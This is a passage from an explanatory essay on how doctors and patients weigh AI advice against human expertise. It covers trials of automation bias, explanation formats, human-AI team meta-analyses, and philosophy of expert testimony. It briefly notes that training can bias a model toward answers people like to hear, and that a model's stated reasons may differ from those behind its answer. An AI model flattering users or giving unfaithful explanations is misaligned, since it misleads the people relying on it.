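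About 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

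The trial shows that wrong advice lowers accuracy compared with right advice. It doesn't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have alone, because it had no group without AI. Some of the gap may come from losing three helpful answers rather than from being misled by three wrong ones. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped without solving the problem.

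Physicians can also neglect good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to a language model and let others use only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it missed most of the possible benefit.

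Behavior in real clinics may differ from both trials. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which researchers compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. The researchers could hardly tell the two sets apart, which is good evidence that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot, but little evidence of how they would respond to a wrong but plausible recommendation.

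### Accuracy figures and stated confidence

One remedy for both kinds of mistake is to tell people how accurate the machine is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with errors planted in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating averaged from three other language models and shown with a colored traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

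Because the physicians received both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. The case ratings seem more likely to have helped, because a benchmark score is the same for all six cases and so can't help a doctor find the three wrong recommendations. But the errors were easy to catch with the traffic-light ratings, because the researchers had planted them in one model's advice and the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. When errors aren't planted, different models may well make the same mistakes.

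A model can also state its confidence in each answer. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several studies in which people relied less on language models that conveyed uncertainty. Relying less helps only if people mainly reject wrong answers. If a model adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, people who take the warning seriously will reject more right answers too. The warnings have to be calibrated, so that they appear more often on wrong answers.

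### When explanations help

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explaining an AI's advice made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews and answering logic questions. Although explanations give people reasons to examine, which a confidence figure does not, they did not help people tell good advice from bad.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check. Their study used mazes, where a person can follow a proposed route to see whether it runs into a wall. A good explanation of such a route works much like a certificate. But an explanation that only gives plausible reasons for a diagnosis may take as much expertise to check as the diagnosis itself.

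A large 2026 study supports this distinction. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how Orson Xu and colleagues asked nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, to diagnose skin conditions with an AI tool. Among the public, explanations written by a language model raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong, the largest changes in either direction. Experienced physicians were not swayed by bad advice, even when it came with a convincing explanation. Medical students, who had less practice, were more likely to defer to it.

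If both figures are percentage points, the public gains on average only if the AI is right often enough. With $p$ for the share of cases it gets right, the condition is:

$$13p > 21(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{21}{34} \approx 62\%$$

Many current systems are more accurate than that on common conditions. But reading the explanation could still leave a patient worse off if they have an unusual condition that the AI often gets wrong.

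The form of an explanation also affects how well people use a machine's advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each assessed 20 cases, with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats or no advice. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no advice. A bare diagnosis and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses brought smaller gains that could be due to chance. When the model's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list adopted that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, while those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so in about 30%.

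Radiologists may have done best when shown the model's reasoning partly because the model was most accurate in that format. It was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. But that comparison left out the cases where advice was most likely to matter, so it doesn't settle whether the explanations themselves helped.

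Citations can mislead in a similar way. When the physicians in Chanda's study thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted 77% of its right corrections, versus 34% when they saw no support. But when CORA was wrong, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they saw support, versus 23 of 25 if they did not. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably.

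Paying attention to the citations was still sensible, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians saw a supporting source and on 66% of the others. Physicians who changed their minds because of a supporting source were usually right to do so. But in the few cases where a source appears to support a wrong answer, a physician needs some other reason to doubt it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

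If advice influences what people notice, it may help to make them answer before they see it. A 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's answer. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

Xu's study similarly found that people deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it first, and that even physicians did so. However, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial in which physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion.

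People can still over-rely on a machine when they answer first. Chanda's physicians all answered first, but they gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. Answering first can also encourage under-reliance, because people tend to stick to an answer once they have given it. Logg's participants answered first too, and they moved less than halfway toward advice that was much better than their own guesses. Answering first therefore suits an experienced doctor, whose first answer is worth keeping, better than someone who is mostly guessing.

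### Do people and machines do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

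| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The same, where people did better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI did better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the team did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI. In one set of experiments, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In experiments with the same design, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the team with 69%.

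In more than 95% of the cases, a person made the final decision. That person improves on the machine only if they are right more often than it is when they override it. In the earlier example, Doctor A overrode the program seven times and was right once, while Doctor B overrode it fourteen times and was right eight times. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognizing when the machine is wrong, which would explain why the results for hotel reviews and birds differed so much.

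Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. This fits the mixed results of the individual experiments, since benefits on mazes and harms on diagnoses can cancel out. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and most of the AI systems were much weaker than today's.

More recent reviews of medical AI have found broadly similar results. *Medical Economics* cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 meta-analysis in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one, though the size of the gain varied and many of the studies were at risk of bias. As AI systems improve, more tasks will become like the hotel reviews, where a person who checks every answer makes the result worse.

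An alternative is to decide in advance which parts of a job the person will do and which the machine will do, so that nobody has to judge each piece of advice. Only three of the 106 experiments tried this. The teams gained 0.22 on average, which could easily be chance with so few experiments. Dividing the work well requires knowing where the machine is weaker than the person. At Tufts, for example, the sepsis alarm was much less reliable for patients over 69, so a hospital might ask its doctors to assess those patients without waiting for the alarm.

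## How does trust in machines compare with trust in human experts?

A patient whose doctor disagrees with a computer's diagnosis has to decide which to believe, usually without being able to judge either diagnosis. Patients have the same problem when two doctors disagree. The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

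Philosophers call someone a novice if they lack the knowledge to judge an expert's claim directly. Everyone, including experts, is a novice about most subjects. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could have good reasons for believing one expert over another, and most later work on the problem starts from his answer.

### Depending on other people's word

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that even scientists take much of what they know on trust. His main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after a similar amount of work on the equipment. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they sought. No one person could have done all this, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number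 in the paper.

Hardwig says that in such a case, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. He also concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because an untrained person who overrules a specialist will usually end up with a worse belief.

Mathematicians depend on one another too. Diversity Reading List's *epistemic dependence* describes an argument by Andersen and colleagues that a mathematician gains much by relying on a proof only after several experts have checked it. This protects her work, and later work that relies on it, from other people's errors.

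When the best experts disagree, Hardwig thinks a novice can only suspend judgment or choose on some basis that isn't rational. Goldman is more optimistic. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see a crime but can find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. He lists five kinds of evidence about experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and past results.

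### Arguments

A novice who can follow an expert's argument may be convinced by it directly, but most expert arguments rest on claims that only specialists can judge. Goldman suggests that a novice can still get some evidence about which of two experts knows more by watching them debate, if one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Quick, smooth answers are much weaker evidence, because well-coached witnesses give them too. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic and expects a well-prepared debater to beat any genuine expert who lacks debating skill.

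How well a language model answers objections is very weak evidence that it is right, because it can answer any objection fluently. Its argument is stronger evidence when it includes a certificate that a novice can check.

Some human experts don't give their reasons. *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse* (Boyd, 2023) discusses an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the global economy. The firm cited a proprietary database and more than 100 unnamed experts. Boyd objects that outsiders therefore can't see how the experts respond to criticism, which is one of the signs novices use to recognize expertise. An opaque computer program has the same fault, but its users can at least test it on questions whose answers they know.

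### Agreement from other experts

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word, even if the guru is usually right. He proves this with Bayes' rule. Let $H$ be a claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the fact that each of two experts believes it. The weight of their agreement depends on how much more likely it is when $H$ is true than when $H$ is false:

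$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction measures what the second expert adds. It is 1 for a blind follower, so the novice learns nothing from the second opinion. It is also 1 for someone who follows the first expert 40% of the time, whether the first expert is right or wrong. To add anything, the second expert must have some ability to notice the first one's mistakes, either by investigating separately or by examining the first expert's reasons critically.

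The same is true of AI models. Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 90 right:

| The second model | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a copy of the first | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Repeats half of the first model's mistakes | 85 | 5 | 10 | 94% |
| Makes independent mistakes | 81 | 1 | 18 | 99% |

Two apps built on the same model are close to the case in the first row. Models from different companies probably belong in the middle, because developers train them on much of the same text. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

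Human experts also share textbooks and teachers, and Goldman thinks this kind of dependence is widespread. He doesn't let a simple majority settle a dispute, because the smaller group may be more reliable or more independent. Researchers can measure the overlap between machines by giving several models the same questions and counting shared mistakes, as Knight and Leveson did with separately written programs, but few people would test two surgeons this way.

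### Credentials

Goldman treats a degree or a license as another form of agreement, because the examiners confirm that the holder has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. For a machine, the nearest equivalents are exam scores, regulatory approval and adoption by respected institutions.

An exam score is weaker evidence of competence for a machine than for a person. A medical exam tests only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, but people who pass it have usually learned much of the rest during years of supervised practice. A model may pass after training on thousands of similar questions and still lack skills that examiners assume candidates have. Adoption by hospitals can also mislead people about how well a model works, as it did with Epic's first sepsis model.

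Credentials also become outdated. In *Experts*, Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. A person's expertise takes years to decline in this way, but a software update can make a program's test results obsolete immediately.

### Interests and biases

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could arise without anyone lying, because companies may choose to study their most promising drugs, or researchers may interpret doubtful results generously. Either way, a novice who knows that a drug company paid for a report has a reason to discount it.

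*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) counts freedom from social and economic pressure among the attractions of relying on AI. A program earns no salary, but the company that sells it has a financial interest in its success and chooses the training data, the tests and often which results to publish. Training can also bias the program, for example toward answers that people like to hear. A novice should therefore ask about the seller's interests, as with a drug trial.

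Levy points out that accusations of bias are often hard for novices to assess. People who deny that humans cause climate change may take money from industry, but they reply that climate scientists depend on grants. A novice would need to know a good deal about how the research is done to decide whose incentives distort their work more. The problem is smaller when outsiders can repeat the work, as they did with the Riemann proof.

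### Past results

Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can judge some of an expert's past answers, even if they couldn't when the expert gave them, because some claims become easier to check with time. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car runs after a repair. A mechanic who repeatedly picks the right repair out of many possible ones is unlikely to be guessing.

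A machine's accuracy is much easier to check than a human expert's. A hospital can run a program on thousands of old cases and score every answer, but most patients can't find out how often their doctor's diagnoses were correct, and a juror can't look up how often an expert witness has been right.

A good outcome doesn't always show that a person's or a machine's advice was right. Levy notes that if your new brake pads work well, you can tell that your mechanic knows how to replace brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. To find out whether one mechanic recommends too many repairs, someone would have to assign many drivers to mechanics at random. Similarly, a patient who takes antibiotics after a sepsis warning and stays healthy may never have been in danger. Hospitals can avoid this problem with software by running it without showing staff its warnings, but they can't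 ask a doctor to diagnose patients and leave them untreated.

### Does it take an expert to choose an expert?

Levy objects that a novice would need expertise to apply Goldman's five criteria reliably. To weigh agreement among experts, for example, a novice would have to judge whether they rely on one another too much. Every scientist relies on others, and a biologist may accept the theory of evolution without having tested it. How much reliance is healthy varies between fields and even within them. Opponents of mainstream climate science often admit that most climate scientists disagree with them, but blame groupthink. A novice can't rebut this by counting scientists. The opponents can also point to experts with excellent credentials on their own side.

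Levy compares a novice who tries to settle a dispute between experts to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who judges questions in someone else's field. If experts are unreliable outside their own fields, he argues, novices can hardly do better. Watson (2025) likewise argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria and often gain knowledge that way, but he thinks the criteria only extend the trust people already have. The same reasoning that leads someone who trusts good universities to trust their graduates will lead someone who trusts a fringe institute to trust the wrong people.

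Psychological research gives this some support. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, draw on a review by Hugo Mercier, who found that people judge a source by its past performance, its incentives and whether the majority agrees with it. These criteria are close to Goldman's. People also more readily accept claims that fit what they already believe. Yet sizable groups follow anti-science gurus, so using roughly the right criteria evidently doesn't guarantee a good choice.

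Grundmann is more hopeful. He agrees that most of the criteria are of little use to novices, but thinks two steps are often enough. Novices first assume that working scientists are at least minimally competent, because scientists are selected for training and talent and have to compete openly. They then follow the consensus among those scientists, without having to judge any individual. They should withdraw this trust if they learn that the selection has failed, as it did in the Soviet Union when the state enforced Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity.

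Grundmann's method works well for questions that many scientists have studied, such as whether human activity is warming the climate. It can't persuade someone who already believes that science is corrupt, and it doesn't help a patient choose between two surgeons. It also needs an institution that people have reason to trust. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities served as that institution, since a novice could rely on their certification and on the many people who repeated the checks. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash usually has no comparable institution to rely on.

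Levy's objection is weaker against track records than against the other criteria. Someone with no training in meteorology can see whether it rained as forecast, though it takes some skill to tell whether the forecaster chose easy questions.

### How accurate are human experts?

Choosing between experts matters only if their judgment is worth having. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies, mostly about health and human behavior:

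| Result | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| The formula was clearly more accurate | 63 |
| They were about equally accurate | 65 |
| The experts were clearly more accurate | 8 |

On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts, and their advantage didn't depend on the experts' experience. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from interviews. One advantage of a formula is that it gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while a person's answer may depend on the time of day or the previous patient. The results show that human judgment is often a poor standard for evaluating a machine, but they are not evidence that an opaque system can be trusted, because many of these formulas were simple enough to work out by hand.

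Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the movies tonight, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But people tend to see such exceptions too often, and people allowed to overrule a formula whenever they think they have a special reason usually do worse than the formula alone.

Philip Tetlock found even weaker performance in politics. Over about two decades, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. As a group, they were hardly more accurate than someone who gave every possible outcome the same probability, and they did worse than simple statistical rules. Specialists were no better in their own field than well-informed people from other fields. Famous experts tended to be less accurate than obscure ones, so a novice who chose by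 reputation would have done badly. Tetlock's later tournaments identified some people who forecast well, the superforecasters whom AI systems have recently caught up with.

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why intuition works well for some experts and badly for others. Kahneman had studied errors of judgment and Klein had studied skilled firefighters, but they agreed that intuition is reliable only under two conditions. The situation must contain regular patterns that a person could learn, and the person must have had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions, and some can recognize a dangerous infection before blood tests confirm it. Long-range political forecasters don't meet the first condition. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence doesn't reliably show whether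 the conditions are met.

Based on these conditions, novices without any medical training can ask how soon an expert finds out about mistakes. A surgeon learns about most complications within days, but an emergency doctor may never hear what happened to a patient who went home.

A computer program also needs regular patterns, and more computing power can't make up for their absence. It can train on far more cases than a person could see in a lifetime, and it can combine many weak clues consistently. But it has only the information in its data, so it may miss a change in a baby's color that a nurse notices but nobody has entered in the record.

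In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that nobody has justified treating an expert's opinion as evidence when the truth is uncertain, partly because experts have much the same biases as everyone else. Irrelevant numbers influence judges, for example, and describing a treatment in terms of gains rather than losses influences doctors. To make sure his examples were representative, he searched a database for articles containing the words "expert," "novice," "bias" and "judgment," and found 17 relevant studies.

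That search was bound to favor studies of bias, so it can't show how often experts are right. A doctor whose choice of treatment depends on how someone words the options may still be far better than the patient at recognizing pneumonia. Grove and Tetlock measured accuracy directly, which makes their results more worrying for experts. But those results concern prediction under uncertainty, and they give no reason to doubt a mathematician who says that a short proof has a gap.

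### Can an opaque machine be an authority?

A novice may have excellent evidence that an opaque system is right more often than any available person. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system is an expert to defer to or just a useful instrument.

According to computational reliabilism, people can be justified in believing a computer's output if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed this view for computer simulations and named four sources of reliability: tests of whether the program works as intended and fits the world, checks that its results survive changes in the assumptions, its history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of the experts who use it. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended the view to machine learning. He compared an algorithm to a microscope, which people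 trust because its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what to look for, and other scientists can reject a bad observation.

Durán does not think a high test score is enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Its AUC was 0.95, better than almost any figure for the sepsis models. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that facial features alone could justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal.

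Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West later suggested that the network may largely have learned to recognize smiles. The photographs of non-criminals came from the internet, where people choose flattering pictures of themselves, while those of criminals came from the police. If so, a high score on a test with photographs from the same sources would be no evidence that the network could identify criminals in photographs from elsewhere.

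The example makes computational reliabilism more plausible but also less useful to novices. If reliability depends on good scientific practice as well as on accuracy, someone has to judge the practice, which usually takes an expert. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies the theory to teams of people and machines and adds an indicator that is easier to check. If a team does better than either of its members alone, the paper counts that as one sign of reliability among several.

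Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate they are. They base their argument on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the intellectual abilities and character of the person who has it. IBME's *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich, adds that they allow AI systems a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. Others question whether people can take a machine's word for anything. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* notes that philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack.

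Grundmann argues that human experts must be able to reason from evidence themselves, but need not understand why their answers are right. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, for example, found many correct results without having proofs of them. Grundmann contrasts him with an imagined character, Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a brilliant friend who answers all his questions. Max's answers are almost always right, but he is not a mathematician. Grundmann doesn't apply this standard to machines, but it suggests that a chatbot that only repeats what it finds in textbooks is like Max, while a system that solves open problems has a better claim to expertise.

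Deciding what to do with an answer matters more to a patient than how the answer is labelled. Lange argues that people should weigh a system's answer together with their own evidence, even when the system is more reliable than they are. Lange rejects the view that they should replace their own reasons with the system's answer because mixing in a weaker judgment can only lower accuracy.

The two views often lead to the same choice but differ in how confident a person should be. Suppose a program is right about 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses and a doctor about 70%, with independent errors, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the program says yes and the doctor would have said no, the odds in favor of yes are

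$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 3.9,$$

which is a probability of 79%. If they agree, it is 95%. A doctor who simply adopted the program's verdict would be 90% sure in both cases. The doctor should follow the program either way, but the drop from 95% to 79% might be a good reason to order another test.

Lange recommends following a proven system by default, with four exceptions. People should hold back when the question is outside the system's tested area, when the system shows bias or keeps making the same errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when they have evidence the system probably didn't consider. These rules are sensible, but the last one is the same exception as Meehl's broken leg. A doctor who knows about a drug that isn't in the patient's record should use that knowledge, but one who merely feels that this patient is different should usually follow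 the program.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) also requires that people understand well enough what a technology does, though not how it works inside, before they treat it as an authority. The paper mentions a washing machine that always underestimates how long it will take. Its owner can learn to allow a few extra minutes. A chatbot that answers questions about everything is much harder to learn in this way, because it may be excellent on one subject and poor on the next.

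### Who answers for mistakes?

Patients can ask a doctor what else the symptoms might mean, or whether an allergy would change the advice. A language model will also answer such questions, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. People can forget or misreport their reasons too. A hospital can also test software by changing one fact in a patient's record, such as age, and running the program again to see whether the score changes. It can't do this with a doctor, who will remember the patient.

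Software is easier to correct than human experts. A developer can fix a mistake in every copy at once, whereas each doctor has to learn separately. But until then, every copy makes the same mistake. A patient who wants a second opinion may get a different answer from another doctor, but will probably get the same answer from another hospital that uses the same software.

Human experts can lose their license, job or reputation for their mistakes, and a court can order them to pay damages. These risks give them an incentive to be careful and to admit when they don't know. A program has no such incentive, though the company that sells it might if the law and its contracts leave it responsible for errors. A lawsuit can also compensate someone who has been harmed, which high accuracy can't do.

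Mathematicians have tried to keep a person responsible for machine-made work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on June 2, 2026, is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union and has more than 2,600 signatures. It states that when mathematicians use automated techniques in published research, responsibility for correctness "remains exclusively with the human authors", who are also responsible for citing earlier work accurately. The declaration asks them to disclose which tools they used and to provide formal proofs where feasible.

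This gives readers someone to question and gives authors a reason to check a result before they publish it. How much it adds to the evidence depends on what the author can check. Alpöge can't vouch from his own reading for each of the 17 million lines in the Riemann proof, but he can answer for the statement he claims to have proved, for releasing the complete code and for reporting honestly how he produced the proof. The declaration seems to allow for such cases, since it suggests mathematical organizations might require formal verification or a human description of the central arguments.

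Finding something a responsible person could check is harder in medicine. A hospital can require a doctor to sign off on every sepsis alert, but the score contains no steps to examine. The signature only determines who is to blame for a mistake, unless the doctor has time to see the patient and get a second source of evidence.
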